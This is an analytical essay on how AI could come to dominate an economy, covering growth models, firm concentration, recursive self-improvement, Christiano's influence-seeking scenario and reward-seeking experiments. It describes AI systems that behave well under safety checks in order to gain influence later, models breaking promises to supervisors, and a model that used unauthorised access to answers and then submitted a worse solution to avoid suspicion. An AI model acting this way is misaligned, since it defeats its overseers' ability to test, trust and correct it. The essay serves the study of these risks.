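An economy that doubled every 13 weeks would grow sixteenfold in a year. That figure is for the whole economy, so the growth need not come from one machine. If a thousand equal companies all doubled every 13 weeks, each would still have a thousandth of the total at the end of the year.

Hanson's explanation of how AI could cause this growth doesn't involve a dominant machine either. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap machines that did most mental work as well as people, but no better, would affect nearly every industry at once. Owners could copy a trained machine much faster than parents and schools can raise and train a person, and computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows.

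Many people might not share in such growth, even if many companies did. Hanson expects people who own land, or businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, to get richer about as fast as the economy grows. Wages could fall so low that most people couldn't live on them, although he thinks a small part of the new wealth would be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

An economy becomes concentrated when some companies grow faster than others, and this happens sooner when the whole economy grows faster. If one of a thousand equal-sized companies doubles every 10 weeks while the rest take 13, it will make up half the economy in a little over eight years. With the same proportional advantage in an economy that doubles every 15 years, it would need about 500 years. Rivals and governments would therefore have far less time to respond in the faster economy.

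### Small steps and large lumps

Hanson therefore needs a second premise, that no company will keep such an advantage for long. He bases it on how innovation usually works. A tractor has thousands of parts, and each part can rely on dozens of technologies, so even a large improvement to one part improves the tractor only slightly. He also thinks that most small gains come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. The world economy has more parts and more users than anything else people have made, so it should improve the most smoothly. He notes that no single technology had much visible effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003.

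He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how *lumpy* progress in AI would be, meaning how much of it would come in a few large pieces. Suppose two equally good companies race to make 1,000 independent improvements of equal size. Each will probably make between 47% and 53% of them. If only three improvements matter, there is a one in four chance that the same company makes all three.

This arithmetic assumes that one success doesn't make the next more likely. But if each improvement to an AI system helps its developer find the next one, an early lead can grow even though every step is small. So the size of past innovations is weaker evidence about AI than about tractors.

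Hanson also argues that innovations spread. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he says that most of the world has gained from even the lumpiest innovations in history. An inventor usually makes more money by selling a better engine than by hiding it, and competitors can then take it apart to learn how it works. This seems right for products, but a developer can sell an AI system's answers while keeping the system secret.

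### Curves, dates and chimpanzees

Two transitions are a very small sample from which to predict a third, and the data for the first are poor. Hanson used only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, one of about ten thousand people around two million years ago and one of about half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC.

The model also fits recent growth poorly. In the model, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the two contribute equally to the growth rate, so output should by then double every 12 or 13 years. But world output took 19 years to double to $74 trillion in 2019, according to David Roodman's article for the funder Open Philanthropy.

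Roodman describes the same history as one long acceleration, in which the economy has, on average, doubled faster as it has grown. The simplest curve of this kind is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to human population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Hanson's best hyperbola for world output gave 2004. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. Neither population nor output can be infinite, so each curve must stop working by the date it gives.

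Hanson's modes fit his data better than the hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, but they have more adjustable parameters. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how many years each doubling of output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20. The first eight look like a smooth acceleration, but a gradual switch from farming to industry would look much the same. The last two doublings took longer, which fits neither model well.

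Both curves describe only the total, which could come from ten thousand companies or from one, so choosing between them wouldn't settle whether AI will become concentrated. Hanson's case against a takeover therefore depends on the second premise. The growth modes mainly show that he can accept very fast change without expecting a single winner.

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected that the choice of comparison decides the answer. AI is naturally compared to farming and industry if it is another economic innovation, and to the arrival of humans if it is a new kind of mind. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar overall design, but humans have far more than three times the power of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a fairly small improvement in a mind can make an enormous difference to what it can do.

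Hanson accepts that humans mostly displaced pre-human species, and says this happened because those species couldn't share innovations well. A chimpanzee can't buy a human tool or invest in a human company, but people can do both with AI.

*AGIs as collectives*, a forum post, argues that no single human was clever enough to take over the world from chimpanzees, and that millions of people did it together by building up a culture over many generations. This counts against using the human takeover to predict that one machine will dominate. It doesn't show that an economy of AI systems would be safe, though, since chimpanzees lost much of their forest to a large population of humans who had no common plan to take it.

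### Why companies stop growing

Even if no developer pulls ahead, companies might merge. The economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profits gives a firm a reason to expand without limit, so economists had to explain why one firm doesn't produce everything. Hadfield and Koh trace the standard answer to Austin Robinson and Ronald Coase, who argued in the 1930s that the difficulty of coordination limits a firm's size. In Coase's theory, a firm that does work itself saves the costs of dealing with outsiders but has to manage the work, so it grows until managing one more activity would cost as much as buying it.

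For example, say that each division a firm adds saves it 100 in transaction costs, but every pair of divisions costs 2 to coordinate. The 11th division costs 20 to coordinate with the ten already there, so it is worth adding. The 51st costs 100, which cancels out the saving, so the firm stops at about 50. If AI cuts the cost per pair to 0.02, the firm can grow to about 5,000 divisions. If the whole economy has only 1,000 divisions, the firm would absorb them all.

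Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, expects AI to cut coordination costs, mainly because copies of one system can have the same values. People in a company have different interests, so they hide information, compete for promotion and need supervision. Differing interests also prevent some worthwhile trades between companies. Suppose a monopolist's product costs 2 to make, and three buyers value it at 10, 7 and 3. If the seller asks what they would pay, they will all claim that it is worth very little to them. The most profitable single price is 7, so the third buyer goes without, even though she values the product at more than it costs to make. If the seller and buyers were copies of one AI with the same values, they could tell each other the truth and make all three sales.

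The argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* also applies to AI systems with no explicit utility function, as long as they all try to do what the same person wants. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't control everything. He thinks some countries might put their whole economy under one system, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused.

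Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, doubted parts of this. When he worked in large companies, he didn't find that his aims conflicted with theirs, but the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily. Copies with identical values would still have to send each other information. Dai replied, borrowing an idea from Hanson, that the combined company could let its divisions run like separate firms and have its chief executive step in only where coordination was worth the effort. Shah then worried that the divisions would no longer face competitors who could expose their mistakes. Dai answered that they could keep separate accounts, so the company could close those that lost money. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest harmed companies more than other coordination problems did.

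Shah and Dai disagreed about politics. Shah expected competition law and voters to stop companies from becoming too powerful, and he asked what would make a less efficient country disappear if nobody invaded it. Dai thought such a country would survive but lose influence. He recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, and admitted that this example was also a reason to be cautious about using theory to predict the future.

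The step from identical copies to identical aims is the most doubtful part of the argument. Ten thousand copies of one model working for ten thousand owners have different instructions. A copy that negotiates for a bakery has as much reason as a human buyer to hide what the bakery would pay. Dai's argument works if the copies serve one owner or share one final goal, but one company could supply every AI system in an economy without meeting either condition. Where services have conflicting aims, Dai expects competition to push their owners from the kind of arrangement Drexler describes towards a single agent.

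Large companies might have an advantage for other reasons too. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents, like a fleet of self-driving cars, produce data that their owner can use to improve all of them at once. According to the research group Epoch AI, a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a better one, so its output can more than double as long as prices hold up.

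Economists have only begun to study how far this would go. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. As organisational costs fall, the model economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each operate in many industries. It ends with a few firms rather than one. Hadfield and Koh present this outcome as a possibility for economists to investigate, not as a forecast.

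### Leads and lags up to 2026

So far no AI model has stayed ahead for long. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. After February 2024 the top model changed 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In mid-2026 Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

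Hanson would expect this result, but it supports him less than it appears to. The median measures how long each model, rather than each company, stays at the top, so a stay also ends when a company overtakes its own model. Because companies release models at different times, the lead changes hands even if their underlying abilities are level. The index also doesn't measure any lead a company has with a system it hasn't let anyone test.

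There are also few competitors at the frontier. Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models, which developers publish for anyone to run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. A comparison in October 2025 had found a lag of three months.

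A four-month lag is small when the economy doubles every 15 years, since output grows by less than 2% in four months. But if a company's output doubled every three weeks, as at the fast end of Hanson's extrapolation, it would double nearly six times in four months. A rival four months behind would then be producing about a fiftieth as much.

### When AI research speeds itself up

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano notes that the faster AI progresses, the less likely people are to deploy it widely, and that the problems he describes could then occur inside one laboratory. The most likely cause of such rapid progress is AI that improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power, which it calls *self-sustaining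 acceleration*.

In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The process sustains itself if each round of improvement leads to a larger one. From existing estimates, they calculate that for this to happen, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents came into use.

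Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9/15 of the required strength, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. So with the same growth in outside inputs, progress would eventually be two and a half times as fast as without feedback. Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback is getting stronger.

The gap between 9% and 15% isn't large compared with the uncertainty. The threshold depends partly on how quickly algorithms have improved in the past. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that cover the whole process of building an AI system, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. On the model's logarithmic scale, the higher estimate is nearly twice the lower. If the 15% rests on a figure close to the lower estimate, switching to the higher would bring the threshold down to about 8%, and the feedback would already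 be strong enough.

Acceleration could also be temporary. If a training run splits its computing power equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them, the run can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" followed by delays while researchers work on whatever AI can't yet improve. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms, where changes are easy to check, but not at most other jobs. A developer might then be far ahead in AI research but no better than its competitors at running a hospital or a shipping line.

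All of this can happen without rapid growth across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that the feedback can run through the revenue of a single company, which earns more from better AI and spends the money on chips and data to improve it further. This already happens, but at several companies at once, and Drexler expected the research itself to be distributed among many services.

Small differences between companies would matter more as the feedback approached the threshold. If one company gets a 9% gain in research productivity from each point and its rival gets an eighth more, feedback multiplies the first company's rate of progress by about 2.5 and the rival's by about 3.1. If the first company gets 12% and its rival again gets an eighth more, the multipliers are 5 and 10. The slower company might still keep up by copying, as the developers of open models have done so far.

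## How could influence-seeking systems come to dominate an economy?

Christiano thinks people could lose control of AI whether one company pulls far ahead or many have similar capabilities. The second half of *What failure looks like* is about *influence-seeking*, behaviour that gains or keeps control over resources and decisions, whatever the final aim. He writes that the reasoning behind this behaviour could happen inside a single computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents". He describes what would follow if people failed to achieve intent alignment, though his median expectation was that they would achieve it well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

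### Reported crime and actual crime

Christiano begins with a problem that can arise without influence-seeking systems. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Trial and error suits goals that people can measure soon after acting, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. Christiano therefore expects AI to get much better at reducing reported crime, for example, than at preventing crime.

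A police force might choose between policies that each affect reported crime in two ways, by changing how much crime there is and by changing how readily victims report it. Say the two effects are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, with standard deviations of 1% and 3%. If the force tries ten policies and keeps the one with the lowest reported crime, reported crime falls by about 4.9% on average, but actual crime falls by only 0.5%. If an AI system tries a thousand policies, reported crime falls by about 10.2% and actual crime by 1%. The longer search reduces actual crime a little more, but most of the extra fall in reported crime comes from victims reporting less of it.

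Pursuing a proxy harder doesn't always make things worse. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that since the Industrial Revolution people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has kept improving. Christiano agrees that people would get richer for a while, but he expects trouble once AI systems can outwit the people who check them. Companies would then make their profits mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors who wanted to improve the world would pay advisers who were good at persuading them that their money had done so.

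At first people could choose better measures and ban the worst tricks. But as the economy became harder to understand, they would need AI to find the fixes too, and trial and error would favour fixes that only looked successful. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would work against any large reform. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

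All of this can happen without the economy having a represented goal. Its drift towards measurable results is a tendency, which becomes self-correcting once the systems that profit from a measure find ways around each reform. An observer might also predict much of the economy's behaviour by assuming that it was trying to look prosperous, which would be an as-if goal. The individual systems do need targets, but these can be as ordinary as next quarter's profit.

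One commenter expected people to solve this problem by default, because better AI could also improve human reasoning. That would help if people could tell good advice from persuasive advice, but Christiano thinks the quality of advice is hard to measure.

### What a search might find

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Training tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps adjusting the ones that score well. Christiano argues that once policies understand the world well enough, some of the ones tried may seek influence, and training won't remove them.

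An AI system that buys wheat might aim to control as much money as possible in the long run. During training, its best plan would still be to buy wheat cheaply and on time, because its developers would otherwise change or scrap it. It would therefore score as well as a system that aims only to do the job.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many final aims make influence useful, but few match what the developers intended, so influence-seeking could be the more common result. However, training changes a policy gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it was still too simple to benefit from seeking influence. If it then became sophisticated before learning the intended goal perfectly, a little more influence-seeking could still raise its score as much as a better grasp of the goal. Christiano considers it very plausible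 that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

A commenter was sceptical because of an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Its reward function was faulty, so it collected power-ups instead of completing the race correctly. If it had been planning to collect power-ups for as long as possible, it should have raced properly so that its developers would trust it and leave it running. The obvious explanation is that the system had no information about its developers, but the commenter doubted that such information would have changed its behaviour.

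Safety testing could make influence-seeking systems more common. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate systems seeks influence. The others fail 10% of safety checks through honest mistakes, while the influence-seekers recognise the checks, take extra care and fail only 1%. If developers discard every system that fails a check, influence-seekers will make up about 6% of the survivors after 20 checks and 54% after 50. But if the influence-seekers fail 20% of the checks, only about one survivor in 36,000 will be an influence-seeker after 50. Testing can therefore concentrate influence-seekers or almost eliminate them, depending on whether they fail less or more often than the other systems.

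Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and he thinks they work only while the suppressor understands something that the influence-seeker doesn't. If AI systems come to reason better than people, other AI systems will have to do the checking, and those systems could seek influence too. Drexler's panels of dissimilar critics might help if developers can make them dissimilar enough.

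This part of the account requires some members of the economy to represent goals. A pattern can spread without a plan, as a weed does, but a system that behaves well under inspection and plans to behave differently later has to represent its goal and predict what would happen if people found out. The economy as a whole still doesn't need a goal. It would move towards the goals of its most influential members, just as the two-trader market bought more x when A got richer.

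### A failure that people can't reverse

Influence-seekers would at first gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They might sell good services, or give sensible advice so that more people consulted them. Now and then one would fail openly, for example when an automated company stole its customers' money. If people dealt with these small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that was alarming enough to justify expensive precautions.

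Meanwhile, people would come to depend on AI. In a city where ten thousand AI systems handle the food supply, people can replace one faulty lorry dispatcher. But if most of the systems fail at once and nobody remembers how to run the depots by hand, the city may not recover. Christiano calls this kind of simultaneous failure a correlated automation failure. Once people could no longer recover from one, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to keep behaving well, because they might gain more by controlling whatever was left.

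He thinks the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would misbehave, putting others in situations unlike any in their training and causing them to fail too. People could also lose control quietly. A general might give an order that the machines did not follow, then find that the machines he needed for his response did not follow his orders either.

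The word "influence" misled some readers. A Vox article took it to mean skill at persuading people, whereas Christiano considered control of the military a central example. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that the essay's mild language hid that AI systems would end up commanding armies.

Ngo also objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they should police one another and try to prevent it. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely to happen.

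Dai replied that a breakdown might still look better to these systems than waiting, because people could later organise to take their influence back. Suppose a system controls 10% of an economy's resources. After a breakdown, it would have a one in four chance of controlling 30% and would otherwise have nothing, so a breakdown is worth 7.5% to it on average, and it should prefer stability. But if it expects people to take everything back with a probability of one half, stability is worth only 5%. (This assumes that the system cares only about averages. A more cautious one might still prefer stability.)

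Dai also argued that the systems wouldn't need a strong agreement. In China's Warlord Era, which began in 1916, many military commanders stopped obeying the central government and ruled their own territories without any binding pact. This is good evidence that many agents can defect at about the same time without a conspiracy, but weaker evidence that the result would be permanent, since a new government had at least nominally reunited most of the country by 1928.

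Ngo thought that how easily influence-seeking systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe and profit from it depended on how much power each had. It seemed difficult to him if they were as powerful as today's companies, and fairly easy if they were as powerful as countries. Dai also suggested that the systems might avoid a breakdown because they expected to gain control of nearly everything anyway. He thought their control would be almost as bad as a breakdown.

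### What an agent can earn

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson treats Christiano's story as a claim about the principal-agent problem, which economists have studied for decades. An agent's *agency rent* is what she earns above the minimum she would accept for the work, because the principal can't see everything she knows and does.

For example, a wholesaler hires an agent to arrange a deal that will bring in 100 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 80% if she works hard and 40% if she doesn't, and hard work costs her the equivalent of 10. If he could watch her, he would pay her 10 and keep 70 on average. But he sees only whether the deal succeeds, so he offers a bonus for success. Hard work raises her chance of getting the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 25 to make the effort worthwhile. With a bonus of 25 she earns 20 on average, and 10 of that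 is agency rent. The wholesaler keeps 60.

The agent in this example already reasons perfectly, so a cleverer one wouldn't cost the wholesaler any more. If every sum doubles, the rent also doubles, but the wholesaler is still better off than before. Hanson expects delegation to AI to follow roughly this pattern, with people and AI systems both gaining as AI becomes more capable. Christiano, as Hanson reads him, thinks the losses from delegation would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up catastrophically worse off. Hanson knows of nothing in the literature that supports this view.

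Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence isn't on Hanson's list. In fact, he says, most models assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents. (His list doesn't clearly favour either side when it comes to AI. Copies of one model may find it easy to coordinate, but agents who are easy to replace have less bargaining power.)

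Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing cleverer managers, or if all the available managers became cleverer, and he suspects the child would do better. He also thinks that even if AI proved an unusually difficult agent, people should wait until they know more about it before trying to solve the problem.

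### The child's neighbours and protectors

Christiano replied that the child would suffer when the king next door got much cleverer advisers. To keep up, the child would have to rely more and more on their own advisers, until the competition between the kingdoms was too complicated for a child to follow. Hanson asked for a model in which two rivals both lose because they can both get better agents. Christiano didn't offer one, but a model of income alone wouldn't settle the question, because the child can lose control without losing money.

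Christiano also denied that his story required unusually large rents. Ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively richer, and people might then have less say over the future even if they also grew richer. Suppose AI systems control 1% of all wealth, and their holdings double every 5 years while people's double every 20. After about 44 years, the AI systems control half of all wealth, although people are more than four times as rich as they were at the start. If a conflict breaks out, people could also lose what they have gained. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

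This scenario depends on AI systems keeping something for themselves. Hanson and Christiano agree that most of the wealth AI produces could go to its owners, just as most of what slaves produced beyond their subsistence went to slave owners. What an AI system keeps, its rent, might be spare computing power it can use for its own purposes. A system that people switch off after each job would have trouble saving any.

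Another AI researcher, Stuart Armstrong, took Hanson's example literally and looked at what happened to real child rulers. In 1483 Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, who became Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists rarely study such cases because they mostly look at places where strong institutions punish agents who go too far. Those institutions might not be strong enough to punish powerful AI systems.

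A commenter objected that Armstrong had picked only the rulers who fell. To show that a gap in ability is dangerous, Armstrong would need to compare how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones. Without that comparison, his examples show only that agents sometimes take everything, not that cleverer agents do so more often.

### What the models leave out

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economics literature for models that resembled the case Hanson and Christiano were arguing about. They found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Hanson had said that such models existed and didn't show very large rents. When a reader asked for references, he linked to three papers, but in each, either the agent was the less rational party or both were equally limited.

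The results also depend heavily on details. In the wholesaler example, the rent exists only because the agent can't pay for the job in advance. If several equally good agents could, they would bid up to 10 for it and the rent would disappear. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents would inevitably earn some rent, but corrected this after Dai questioned it. They concluded that they couldn't tell from the literature how large AI systems' rents would be, since complicated tasks tend to raise rents and competition between copies might lower them.

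Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can make a failed deal look like a success at no cost to herself, and he hasn't thought of this. Her best plan is to do no work and collect the bonus every time. He pays her 25 each time, but only 40% of the deals succeed, so he keeps 15 on average instead of 60. He would have kept 40 on average if he had offered no bonus.

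The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that this kind of result follows immediately from its assumptions, which may be why economists have paid it little attention. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubted that more such models would help, because people need to know whether they will overlook a disastrous action, and a modeler can only assume that they will or won't. A commenter replied that the supply and demand model is just as simple, and people still find it useful.

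Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Armstrong thought advanced AI might make this assumption unrealistic. Garfinkel suggested that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't hold the systems to their agreements, but that helps only if people discover the problem while they can still manage without the systems.

Later writers disagree about how far the economics applies to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information, already has concepts for AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds the economics and law of agency useful for identifying problems such as disloyalty and hidden information. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will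 work on systems that act very quickly, in huge numbers and for reasons nobody can interpret.

Hanson has shown that hiring a much cleverer agent isn't enough by itself to ruin a principal, and he is right to ask what makes AI different. His critics plausibly answer that people may not know what AI systems can do, may not be able to punish them, and may lose influence even as they get richer, but none of these critics has shown how likely a disaster is. Researchers have also written little about what agents do with their rents. As Carlier and Davidson put it, if an agent buys a gun with her pay and later shoots her employer, agency rents don't measure his loss.

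### High scores or influence?

AI developers have to find out what an agent wants, whereas economists can assume it. In the comments on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reader described a 2023 experiment by S. Phelps and R. Ranson in which AI agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were working for in a simple online shopping task. But GPT-4 seemed to be sticking rigidly to values from its earlier training, which is different from seeking influence.

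More recent experiments have tested models for *reward-seeking*. Developers often train a model with a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that aims for a high score behaves like one that does what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader by training two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

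Researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
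|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it learned from the invented documents. It became honest when it believed honesty would score well, even though it also believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished no matter what. A developer who saw only its honest behaviour could easily have mistaken it for a model that cared about keeping promises.

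The same pattern appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop in a program. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

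To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat changed much less, which matched its trainers' impression that it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

These experiments are good evidence that training can make a model care more about its score, at least before safety training, but they don't show why. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or it might want one so that developers will leave its other aims alone and give it more influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The difference is crucial to Christiano's argument because only a model with the second motive has a reason to behave well now so that it can do something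 else later.

Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives that could all produce high scores in training. It uses "influence-seeker" more narrowly than Christiano does, for a pattern that seeks to shape what the AI does once people are using it as an end in itself, whereas a schemer seeks influence as a means to something else.

| Motive | What it aims for | How far ahead it looks | If developers offer a high score for obvious misbehaviour |
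|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high score on the current task | To the end of the task | Takes the offer if it believes it |
| Influence-seeking (narrow sense) | To keep shaping what the AI does | Through the period of use | Refuses, to avoid discovery |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that influence would serve | Possibly decades | Refuses, to avoid discovery |

The last column describes what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". Developers could give a model real control over its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its score to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do this even if it knows the developers will replace it afterwards. In practice, it might not trust the offer, especially if earlier models had lost out by accepting similar ones.

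Reward-seekers might also help catch each other. A reward-seeking model that monitors a copy of itself has little reason to hide the copy's misbehaviour, because its own score depends on reporting it. An influence-seeker, which aims to stay in use, might keep quiet if it expected developers to withdraw both copies. So the immune systems that Christiano describes could work against reward-seekers but fail against influence-seekers.

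Redwood Research warns that developers who find signs of reward-seeking and train against them may end up with a model that is better at hiding, which is a harder problem than the one they started with. A company racing its competitors would have to use a model with visible faults, train the signs away, or fall behind. The argument relies on a principle from an earlier Redwood Research essay, that training can be expected to favour motives that lead a model to do whatever gets those motives selected.

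The principle doesn't settle which motive training will produce. Scheming requires an extra step of reasoning, from a distant goal to the need for a good score today. If that step never improves the score during training, it may disappear and leave a model motivated only by the score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment in existing models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly centred on doing well in training and tests. It describes such models as notably safer than schemers in many ways, but still a serious concern.

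Some behaviour is hard to classify. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An influence-seeker would give up part of its score to avoid attention, but a model that cared only about its score might do the same if it expected to get nothing if caught cheating.

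## Does competition select for machines that promote themselves?

The most dangerous influence-seekers Christiano describes make plans. But machines could also come to control most of an economy without any of them planning it, because whatever grows fastest eventually makes up most of the total.

Suppose every firm earns 10% a year on its capital. Machine-run firms reinvest all of it, while human owners spend 3 points and reinvest the other 7. The ratio of machine-run capital to human-owned capital then grows by a factor of 1.10/1.07, or about 2.8%, each year. If machine-run firms start with 1% of all capital, they hold half of it after about 166 years. If AI raises the return to 100% and human owners spend 30 points, the factor is 2.00/1.70 and machine-run firms hold half after about 28 years.

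The machine-run firms in this example gain share because they pay nothing out to owners. They aren't better at anything, and they don't want anything. If they had shareholders who insisted on the same 3 points, their share would stay at 1%.

People don't get poorer in the example either. Their capital and yearly consumption both grow about 75,000-fold over the 166 years. But no real economy could grow that much without running short of land or energy, and once something is scarce, machines that keep multiplying can leave less of it for people.

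### Hardware, electricity and consumption

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) study an economy where electricity is the scarce resource, with its supply fixed at 1. Firms combine hardware with electricity to produce output. Each unit of output can become either a unit of new hardware or a unit of consumption goods, which are all that people care about. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so some output must replace it.

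Suppose H units of hardware and E units of electricity produce 3HE/(H + E) units of output. This formula is only an illustration, and it doesn't meet every technical condition in the paper, such as the condition that the first scrap of hardware be infinitely productive. With E = 1, consumption is 3H/(H + 1) − H, which is largest when H is about 0.73. Beyond that, each extra unit of hardware adds less to output than is needed to replace it.

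| | Efficient economy | Machine-only economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.73 | 2 |
| Total output | 1.27 | 2 |
| Output that replaces hardware | 0.73 | 2 |
| Consumption | 0.54 | 0 |

Total output is 58% higher in the machine-only economy, so anyone who watched only that figure would think the economy was booming.

If people decide how to divide the output, a competitive market reaches the outcome in the efficient column. Ely and Szentes then let software decide instead. Each machine is a unit of hardware plus an AI, and the AI is a number, h. The machine first makes h new machines, then turns whatever is left into consumption goods. Each new machine gets a copy of the software of the machine that made it. People still decide how much electricity each machine receives, so they can unplug any of them.

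At the efficient setting, h = 1, each machine gets 1.37 units of electricity and produces 1.73 units of output, of which one unit replaces the machine and 0.73 go to people. If a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.1, that machine uses the same electricity to make 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.63 units for people. Its descendants grow by 10% a generation while the ordinary machines only replace themselves, so the descendants' share of all machines rises from one in a million to one in a hundred in about 97 generations.

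Firms can prevent this if the software is transparent, because buyers can then pay a different price for each kind of machine. If they pay 1 for an ordinary machine and nothing for one with h = 1.1, a firm that owns the mutant can sell only the 0.63 of consumption goods, while the electricity would cost it 0.73. The firm does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the mutant has no descendants. The first welfare theorem holds in this economy, and the efficient outcome can survive mutations.

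Transparency doesn't guarantee this, however. The efficient outcome is also an equilibrium if every machine sells for 1, whatever its software. A mutant's total output is then worth as much as an ordinary machine's, so its owner has no reason to unplug it, and it spreads. Transparency helps only if buyers use what they know and pay less for mutants.

If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell for the same price and get the same electricity, so any machine with h above 1 spreads. The only stable equilibrium is then the machine-only economy, where each of the two units of hardware gets half a unit of electricity, produces one unit of output and uses all of it to replace itself. Machines that reserved any output for people would each produce less than one copy of themselves and die out.

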